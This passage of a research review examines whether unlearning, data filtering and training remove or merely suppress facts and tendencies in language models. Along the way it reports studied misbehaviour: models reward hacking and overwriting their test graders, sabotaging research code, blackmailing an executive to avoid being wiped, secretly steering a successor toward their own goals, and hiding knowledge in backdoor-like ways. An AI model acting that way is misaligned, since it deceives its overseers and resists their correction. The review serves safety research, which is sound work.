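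Lee, Foote and colleagues didn't test a tendency, for which the comparison would probably be less clear. A model that has never insulted anyone may still have learned the words, how to recognise contempt and what hurts people, so it might need only a few examples to start insulting people. For instance, the model that Jain and colleagues trained without plot twists soon began to write them when trained to, though less often at first than the model that had once written them. If a never-toxic model became toxic almost as fast as a detoxified one, the detoxified model's quick return to toxicity would be very weak evidence about whether the detoxification had removed anything.

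### Savings

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the word "savings" for the faster relearning of something apparently forgotten. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings in a language model, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B had one of three histories with each fact:

- The first learned the fact itself.
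- The second read about Myrorak, and read that something else's element was zoridium, but never saw the two together.
- The third learned a wrong answer, that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. Finally, Zhou taught every copy the correct fact and compared how quickly they learned it.

The measure is the log-odds of the right answer,

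$$L = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is its probability among eight possible answers. Savings are the average rise in *L* over the first few training steps for the copies that had once known the fact, minus the average rise for the copies that had only seen its parts. They came to 0.177, which means that the odds of the right answer grew about 1.19 times as much. If they had grown ninefold in the second history, they would have grown almost elevenfold in the first. Copies that had learned the wrong answer did no better than those that had only seen the parts, so practice at answering a question about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the savings.

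By a rougher calculation, earlier training on a fact saved about 18% of the training steps needed to teach it from nothing. The effect is small and comes from one model, in which the forgetting was caused by ordinary further training, not unlearning. The forgetting was also incomplete, though the savings remained when Zhou adjusted for what the model could still recall. An invented fact can leave a trace that makes it easier to teach again. This is compatible with the failure to recover the random birthdays, because a trace may speed up relearning but be too weak to restore the fact on its own.

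Zhou's design could be adapted to study tendencies, though Zhou doesn't propose this. Researchers would train one copy of a model to insult people and another on the same insults in a setting that doesn't invite imitation, such as moderators' reports. They would then detoxify both copies and retrain them on the same few insults. Both would already have been trained on the words, so if the first copy returned to insulting people faster, that would suggest its old tendency had survived.

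### Predicting what will return

If suppression differs from removal, tests run before retraining should show which targets will come back. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tests this in 398 unlearned models by scoring how well the forgotten answers can still be decoded from each model's activations. Models with higher scores before retraining recovered more afterward. But according to Zhou, the score doesn't reliably identify which individual facts will return.

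Ordinary probes are less dependable. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, even though retraining restores the facts. RMU leaves little for a probe to detect in the activations, but the weights can still hold the information. Probes can therefore give good evidence of suppression when they find the facts, but finding nothing is poor evidence of removal.

### Shared wording

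*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes the idea that retraining on a related subject brings back forgotten facts most easily. In an earlier benchmark that supported the idea, the texts closest to the forgotten subject also received more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and their co-authors gave all the texts the same number of steps, the closest texts lost most of their advantage. For facts about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about him.

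In the main experiment, a model learned 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of the authors. It was then retrained on related text to see whether it could again give those ten authors' full names. Retraining on other facts about the same ten, such as where they were born, did little. Retraining on questions that asked for other authors' full names, in almost the same words, worked much better. After one course of unlearning by gradient ascent, the other facts restored none of the names, while the questions about other authors restored names within a few steps.

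The answers all began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning raised the loss on this phrase more than on the names, so when retraining made the phrase probable again, the names came back with it. To prevent this, the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. With enough unlearning, no names returned, and the model kept more of what it knew about the other authors.

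This may also partly explain Deeb and Roger's results, since their T and V questions share a format. It doesn't undermine their conclusion, because a model can't infer the year of Pac-Man's release from a question's format.

The same paper compares gradient ascent and NPO with DPO and with training the model to say that it doesn't know. DPO and the "don't know" training made the model stop giving the names sooner, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps of retraining. When the target is toxicity, DPO leaves the toxic units in place. It therefore seems to suppress both facts and toxicity rather than remove them, which suggests that the method matters more here than the target.

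### Models that resist retraining without having forgotten

Slow relearning can also be misleading as evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP material. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the others regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they could do very little.

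Resistance can also depend on the learning rate used in retraining, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried five rates on models from ten earlier methods. At the lowest rate, the model treated with a method called TAR appeared highly resistant, with accuracy on hazardous biology still at 31% after 510 steps. At the higher rates, it passed 60% within about 66 to 126 steps. All ten methods failed at some rate, though a model pretrained on filtered data resisted longest.

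The untouched Llama model started at 48% and also passed 60%, usually within 30 steps. So part of every model's gain was new learning, as with the ten toxic examples.

Rosati and colleagues then built a defence that makes a model resist retraining without forgetting anything. It greatly magnifies the effect of some weights and adds layers that cancel the magnification, so the model's outputs stay practically the same but training becomes unstable. When they applied a strong version to an ordinary Llama model and trained it on harmful replies, the model broke down at every learning rate they tried. They also prove that a skilled attacker can undo any protection of this type by making the model larger. Until an attacker does this, the model would pass a relearning test despite keeping all its knowledge and tendencies.

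## Whether it helps never to learn the thing

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted fact or tendency. Retraining would then have to teach it from scratch, because the model has no hidden version to recover. Filtering has worked well against dangerous knowledge but less well against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, and some experiments suggest it makes those tendencies harder to correct later. This may reflect a real difference between facts and tendencies, but the experiments also used different filters, models and tests, which could also explain the results.

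### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their main filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which another language model had extracted from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a short final phase on higher-quality text. A gentler version used a trained classifier to spare harmless documents in the final phase, and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

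WMDP's biology questions are easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the other 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the model with the stricter filter scored 34.7%. Guessing scores 25%, so the stricter filter removed a little under half of the accuracy above chance. In a harder format, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability. The filtered models did about as well as guessing in this format. Tests outside biology showed no clear loss.

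Next, they retrained the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

Ten thousand training steps is still not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think good training texts would be harder to get, since the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to put together.

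### When the prompt contains the answer

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did.

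Filtering had therefore kept out facts but not the general ability to use them, since a model can learn from text on any subject how to understand a technical passage and find what answers a question. In Ryle's terms, the filtered model lacked even museum-possession of the facts, but it could use one as soon as the prompt supplied it. The result also fits Stanley and Williamson's later view that a skill is a disposition to form knowledge when it is needed. The model seems to have kept such a disposition and lacked only the facts.

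But these questions mostly test reading. Working out why an experiment failed is closer to what a biologist knows how to do, and no abstract would contain the answer. The filtered models may have lost abilities like that along with the facts, and this test couldn't detect the loss.

Models with circuit breaking, by contrast, did badly even when the answer was in the prompt, so the safeguard apparently blocks the use of biological information whatever its source. The two methods worked well together, though no combination withstood someone who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

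### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added abusive text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

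They expected toxic text to give the model a more distinct direction for toxicity. A network has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measured the overlap of a feature *i* as its largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. In a tiny network with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as they added examples of it.

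Overlap matters for steering, which detoxifies a model by pushing its activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. If the toxic direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless subject such as anatomy, pushing an activation 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from anatomy. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units.

In Olmo, probes on the model trained on 25% toxic text were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The gain was clearer among the most accurate probes, which steering relies on.

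The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% toxic data, which responded best to steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary text, so a rise means damage to the model's general ability.

| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
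|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
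| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Toxic text made the model more toxic before steering, but the same steering then reduced its toxicity to below that of the clean model. With more than 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Other abilities hardly changed. MMLU accuracy went from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20%, and the average on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%.

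Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained on toxic text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gave the actual next token a little over half as much probability as before. Comparing treatments that did similar damage is therefore fairer than comparing equal strengths of steering. At a loss of about 2.85, this model was much less toxic than the other on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). DPO gives stronger evidence, because it did about the same damage to both models and the gap was large on both sets of prompts.

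The experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues shows that toxicity is easier to suppress in a model that has learned more about it. It does not show that toxicity is easier to remove, because steering leaves the weights unchanged and DPO leaves the toxic units in place. Anyone with the weights can turn the steering off, leaving a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

The clean model had trained on almost no toxic text and still scored 31 and 41. A model can apparently learn enough about hostility from ordinary writing to continue a hostile prompt in the same manner, but it can't learn the details of a virus from writing about something else.

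### Safe text and weaker refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data reduces compliance with harmful requests. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections. They then taught each model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Finally, they trained it on school mathematics problems, because harmless training like this often weakens refusals.

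After the mathematics training, a model pretrained on the unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none. Compliance fell to 33.6% when they put back the moderately harmful texts, rewritten to explain the risks. It fell to 25.1% when they added refusals based on the worst texts, and to 20.0% when they added moral lessons as well.

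The rewritten texts and refusals show the model how to behave, so their success doesn't mean that harmful text is useful in itself. Only the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is relevant to that question, and it is small. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that training only on safe text throughout gave the least safe models before any post-training. But every other model in the comparison had trained on refusals and rewritten texts for at least part of the time. The comparison therefore supports adding those texts, but it can't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing.

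O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. After about 1,200 steps of training on harmful replies, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was much more vulnerable than the other to prompts that contained several examples of harmful replies.

Those examples restored compliance, much as the abstracts restored biology knowledge, by putting into the prompt what the filter had kept out of training. But an attacker has to supply less to restore compliance, because a handful of harmful replies can change how a model responds to every request that follows, while an abstract only helps it answer questions about one paper.

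### A hypothesis about precise knowledge

As an explanation, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can build a lasting safeguard against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity or attempted compliance, because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to show them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

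The hypothesis combines precision and rarity, which don't always occur together. The experiments behind it also differ in at least three other ways: filter quality, model size, and whether the filter removed the kind of text from which models learn the target.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests how much the choice of filter matters. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, either by dropping whole documents or by blocking only the medical tokens within them. They then estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, it was about 30 times less with document filtering and over 7,000 times less with token filtering. Since the two results differ by a factor of more than 200, a poor result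 against toxicity could be due to the filter used. Document filtering works worst when the unwanted text is a small part of a page, and an insult is often one sentence in an otherwise harmless page. However, O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with a simple list of terms.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Filtering out medicine reduced Rathi and Radford's largest models to roughly chance on two medical exams, and those models were about the size of Maini and colleagues'. Size remains a possible explanation because filtering out medicine became more effective as the models grew, and both experiments on toxic or harmful text used much smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did.

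Their results also suggest that rarity isn't required. Medicine is a common subject, and they chose a collection of educational web pages partly because it had plenty of biomedical text. Any one medical fact may still be rare, so precision remains a possible explanation.

They also found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Maini and colleagues' explanation suggests that a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it, which would predict the opposite result. Perhaps a model can recognise a medical question while knowing very little about medicine, but has to have read a lot of abuse before it can recognise a veiled insult.

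The remaining difference is what each filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues removed papers about viruses and then asked the model about viruses, whereas Maini and colleagues removed harmful text and then measured whether the model followed instructions. A model learns to follow instructions from ordinary examples of instructions and answers, which a filter for harmful content would not remove. Filtering may have failed here because those examples were still in the training data. It would fail for a fact too if the filter missed the documents that state it.

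### Filtering out talk of misbehaving AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text that plausibly does teach the tendency they measured. Novels, news and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that is told it is an AI might act the same way. The researchers used a list of terms to remove nearly all text about AI, positive or negative, which was 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They also trained models on unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly.

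In each test scenario, the models chose between two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it pursue the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, like the second option here, before and after the same post-training.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
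| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 11% |

Filtering alone reduced the tendency, contrary to what the hypothesis suggests, and the reduction survived post-training. Random guessing would give 50%, so the reduction wasn't a result of the model not knowing the answers. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues wrote no documents, filtering cut misaligned choices from 40% to 22%. Adding good examples worked far better, as it did for Maini and colleagues, and filtering made little further difference after that.

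After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on filtered data, similar to the result with 4chan text. But this depended on when the documents appeared in pretraining. When they appeared only in the last 1%, the rate was 74% before post-training and 48% after, worse than with no added documents.

This experiment is also the closest match for the one on biology. O'Brien worked on both, and Tice and colleagues built their unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. The models have the same number of weights, and both teams used lists of terms that flagged 8% to 9% of the pretraining documents. Filtering also had similar immediate effects, removing a little under half of the above-chance accuracy in biology and between 31% and 45% of the misaligned choices. When the model, main corpus and type of filter are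 roughly the same, most of the apparent difference between knowledge and tendencies disappears.

One reason may be that documents about misbehaving AI are easy to recognise because they contain words such as "superintelligence", just as documents about dangerous viruses contain technical terms. Contempt, by contrast, can appear in a text about anything. Whether filtering works may therefore depend more on how easily a filter can find the relevant text than on whether that text teaches a fact or a tendency.

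The difference reappears when people retrain the models. Training on more than 700 million tokens of harmless Python code and multiple-choice questions left misalignment rates roughly unchanged. But when Tice and colleagues trained four of their models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection. For instance, the filtered model argued for strictly enforced gender roles after training on bad medical advice.

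This supports the hypothesis's claim about durability, though the two retraining tests aren't equivalent. As with dates and insults, a model learns different facts from each scientific paper but much the same lesson from every example of harmful advice. A fairer test would retrain the filtered and unfiltered versions of both models on equal amounts of text that teaches the target, and record how long each filtered model stayed behind its unfiltered counterpart. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the gap should last much longer for biology. Both teams have released their models, so other researchers could run this test without pretraining new ones.

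## Whether changing what a model reads changes how it behaves

When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, their models made fewer misaligned choices. If a model's tendencies rest on statements it has learned, such as statements about what kind of assistant it is, then teaching or removing statements should change those tendencies, whereas only practice should change tendencies that are habits.

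Both predictions go beyond what the philosophers held. Intellectualism, the view that knowing how is knowing facts, doesn't cover tendencies. Ryle's claim that drill produces habits leaves open whether something else could change them.

### Documents about cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Hu, Wright and colleagues in early 2025, tested whether training a model on descriptions of a behaviour changes how the model itself behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive review of a phone might exaggerate the phone's features and leave out its reported faults.

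Researchers used a language model to write two collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance in the first collection and never does in the second, where following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Both collections discuss reward hacking without giving examples of a model doing it, and they use related words about equally often. The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, with a few honest examples in the prompt.

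In a base version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on the first collection and fell to 2.9% after training on the second. In XL, from a series of research models, it rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first and fell to 3.5% after the second. In both, the model trained on the first collection cheated about two and a half times as often as the one trained on the second. Vocabulary can't explain the gap, because the two collections shared it. Two other models in the series didn't fit the pattern, since the first collection didn't make L cheat more and the second didn't make S, which often lost track of the task, cheat less.

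One side effect suggests that the models picked up particular claims, not just a general tone. Before this training, XL reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its working notes. That rose to 7.3% after training on the first collection and 2.2% after the second, even though the second made XL cheat less. Hu and colleagues attribute the second rise to documents claiming that serving the user is the best way to earn reward. A model that had absorbed that claim would probably think more about reward and cheat less.

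The effects also appeared in other tasks. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model trained on the first collection agreed with users' politics more often. It also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection.

More realistic post-training removed the worst effects, including the overwriting, but it may have only suppressed some of them. Hu and colleagues also took models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training and rewarded them for cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier trained on the first collection reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

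The results are preliminary, and most of the changes are a few percentage points or less. The collections were also large, at 150 million and 92 million tokens, and the models were trained on them three times at the end of pretraining. A few articles about AI that cheats, scattered through ordinary pretraining data, might have no measurable effect.

### Reasons, advice and practice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with practice more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one test, a model reading a company's emails learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept being wiped. In two other tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of cases on average.

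The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted, but now usually explained why in ethical terms.

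In a third set of transcripts, it was the user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked Claude for advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
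| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant does the right thing in every transcript behind the second and third rows, so examples of the right behavior alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The model may have learned little from the plain transcripts because it apparently wrote them itself and already resisted most of the time. Training a model on what it would have written anyway changes little.

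The advice worked only when the answers were good. Claude finished preparing the answers by rewriting each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, 19% of choices were misaligned.

Giving advice is also a kind of practice, though not practice in resisting blackmail. Ryle held that a marksman shows his skill in the advice he gives as well as in his shots. If respect for other people's rules is also a many-track disposition, one that shows in many kinds of behavior, training one of them might well strengthen the others. The result therefore counts against treating the tendency as a single-track habit like pipe-smoking, but it doesn't show that the tendency consists of statements.

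Direct practice lowered the rate of misaligned choices in situations like those used in training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it didn't reduce misalignment in audits that covered other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained with direct practice, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this practice. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this. Such failures are to be expected if training suppresses a disposition without removing it.

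Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. In models with only a little training on conversations, a large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) similarly reports that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of the specification they are meant to follow.

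To compare formats, the researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the document's content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions, which are closer to a test of behaviour, the two groups did almost equally well. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its information from documents, and that what it learns from conversations is mostly how to use that information.

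A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, which would be museum-possession in Ryle's sense. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this by noting that models with better recall also did better on the blackmail test. This evidence is weak because training on more documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A statement about Claude may have little effect on a model that doesn't treat it as being about itself.

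### When narrow practice spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in other ways too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that in early 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models then became toxic and behaved badly in reply to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which they called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

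The educational version is the important one here because the model practised writing insecure code there too, but the stated purpose made this reasonable. Something closer to a readiness to harm the user therefore spread to other situations, rather than the practice of writing bad code. The code expressed that readiness only when the user hadn't asked for insecure code. Ryle could accept this easily, because he thought the same movements can express different dispositions. Someone who thinks that tendencies rest on statements can also accept it, by supposing that the model learned something like "this assistant harms people".

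In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Hubinger and co-workers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through documents or a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage software, including the code for the research itself.

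The researchers then added one line to the instructions the model saw during training, presenting the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the cheating largely stopped spreading to other behaviour, and the model's final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower than without the line.

Hubinger and co-workers suspect that pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat behaves worse in general unless something breaks the link. Another possible reason is that permission leaves less for training to change. In an invented example, a model cheats 5% of the time without permission and 80% with it. Training it to cheat 99% of the time means raising the log-odds of cheating by 7.5 in the first case but only 3.2 in the second. A smaller change to the model may have fewer side effects.

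Kutasov and colleagues report the reverse effect with good behaviour. When they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, misalignment fell further than it did without the instruction. A model is initially less likely to give a good response after such an instruction, so training has more to change. Under either explanation, the instruction matters because it changes what the model learns from practising the responses, but it doesn't replace that practice.

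The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the spread of misalignment after training on insecure code as erosion of the model's safety alignment. On that account, the malice was already there, and the training weakens something that had been masking it. This could be right about models that have had safety training. It is a less convincing explanation of what Hubinger and co-workers found, because they started from a pretrained model, which had little safety training to erode.

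Good behaviour often spreads less readily. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues give a similar account of why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of those models' safety training consisted of conversations without software tools, but in the blackmail test the model acts as an agent with tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations reduced misalignment in the tests, even though the model never needed the tools.

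Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This doesn't contradict Lindsey, because these results describe the best of many methods the agents tried on problems that researchers already knew how to measure. A developer who wants a model with good character in general can't choose methods that way, because no benchmark covers all the situations in which character shows.

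### Facts that survive a change of wording

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* that even when the target is a fact, unlearning often affects little beyond the form of text it used. Removing a fact should affect every question that depends on it, however the question is worded.

In one study, researchers tried to remove what models knew about 200 famous people, such as the year of Stephen King's birth. One method, rejection tuning, trains the model to answer questions about the person with "I don't know". After this training, the probability of the right answer fell by 58% for direct questions, by 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions, and by 5% when the model had to choose the letter of the right option. DPO, another method, produced the same pattern.

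Rejection tuning seems to have left the fact almost untouched and taught the model to refuse questions that look a certain way. So a method meant to remove a fact can work by adding a narrow tendency instead.

Gradient ascent, which uses running text instead of questions, transferred better across question formats, but still not well. It lowered the probability of the right answer by 49% in the fill-in-the-blank format and by 20% in multiple choice. Ye and colleagues explain that the training made the token "1947" less likely but did not target the letter "A", which stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

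The percentages for multiple choice slightly exaggerate the problem, because a model without the relevant knowledge would still pick the right answer some of the time by chance. Suppose the original model gave the right letter a probability of 80% in a question with four options. Forgetting the answer completely would lower that to 25%, a 69% reduction, so a 20% reduction would be nearly a third of the most that forgetting could produce. Rejection tuning's 5% reduction would still be very small.

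Their own method changes how the model recognises the person. In a few seconds, it edits the weights so that the model treats "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump", and questions about King then bring up information about Trump. This change carried over across formats much better than those made by older methods. Guo and colleagues had similar success targeting the layers that look up an athlete's sport, and both interventions act before the model puts an answer into words. But redirecting King's name doesn't delete the information about him stored in the model, so a question that described him by his novels, without naming him, might still retrieve it.

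*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines the internals of models that other researchers had made unlearn the cybersecurity material in WMDP. It concludes that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where unlearning did generalise, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a planted response triggered by a particular kind of input. An unlearned model can therefore fail questions in many formats and still contain the facts.

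Training a model to unlearn a fact in one format, or to resist temptation in one kind of scenario, thus changes what it does on inputs like those in training and often little else. Training on insecure code had much wider effects, but it added a tendency instead of suppressing one, so the contrast doesn't show that tendencies spread further than facts. A fair comparison would add a fact and a tendency by the same method, then suppress both, and measure how far each change spreads.

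### Telling and training

Hearing a rule and practising it are less distinct for a language model in training than for a person. Training on the sentence "Claude always exploits its tests" raises the probability of each token in it, and so does training on a transcript in which Claude exploits a test. An assistant's reply is also a continuation of a text in which the assistant speaks. Training on documents about Claude could therefore count as practice in writing Claude's part, whether or not the model acquires a belief and acts on it.

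Hu and colleagues' study limits this explanation but doesn't rule it out. None of their documents demonstrated a hack, so the model can't have learned to overwrite tests by imitating an example. But it had occasionally tried to overwrite tests before, and sentences linking Claude with cheating may have made it more likely to do so.

The evidence counts most against the claim that only practice can change a tendency, unless "practice" includes predicting any text, in which case the claim rules out nothing. The rival claim, that tendencies rest on statements, explains why two collections with the same vocabulary changed behaviour in opposite directions. It explains less well why ordinary post-training undid most of the effect of Hu and colleagues' documents, since post-training is largely practice and need not contradict the documents. None of this supports intellectualism itself, which was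 never a claim about tendencies.

Ryle's many-track dispositions fit most of these results, including the spread from advice to conduct and from insecure code to hostility. However, they fit so well partly because Ryle doesn't predict which ways of showing a disposition will change together. The distinction between suppression and removal did predict that training on cases like the test might fail on other kinds of cases, but it doesn't explain why reasons worked better than bare refusals.

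An experiment could separate the effect of telling a model how to behave from the effect of training it on examples of that behavior. The model would have to infer how it should behave from two statements, neither of which describes it behaving that way. To use invented names, one set of documents could say that assistants built by a company called Orrin always admit when they are guessing, and another could say that Orrin built an assistant called Tamsin. No document would mention Tamsin admitting a guess.

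Researchers would train one copy of a model on both sets of documents and then have it answer questions as Tamsin. A second copy would train on the documents about Orrin's assistants but on nothing about who built Tamsin. It would also train on transcripts in which Tamsin admits to guessing, until it admitted to guessing as often as the first copy. Both copies would then train on documents saying that Orrin did not build Tamsin.

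If the first copy's tendency depends on the statement, the correction should weaken that tendency, while the second copy's should persist. Suppose both copies admit to guessing in 40% of the cases where they should, and that after the correction the first copy's rate falls by 25 points to 15% and the second's by 2 points to 38%. Then 23 points of the first copy's tendency depended on what it had learned about its maker. If both rates fell by the same amount, the tendency would not depend on that statement, even if the statement had produced it.

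The first copy might never start admitting its guesses, because models sometimes fail to combine facts from separate documents. Researchers could then ask it directly how Tamsin behaves, to find out whether it had missed the inference or had made it but not acted on it.

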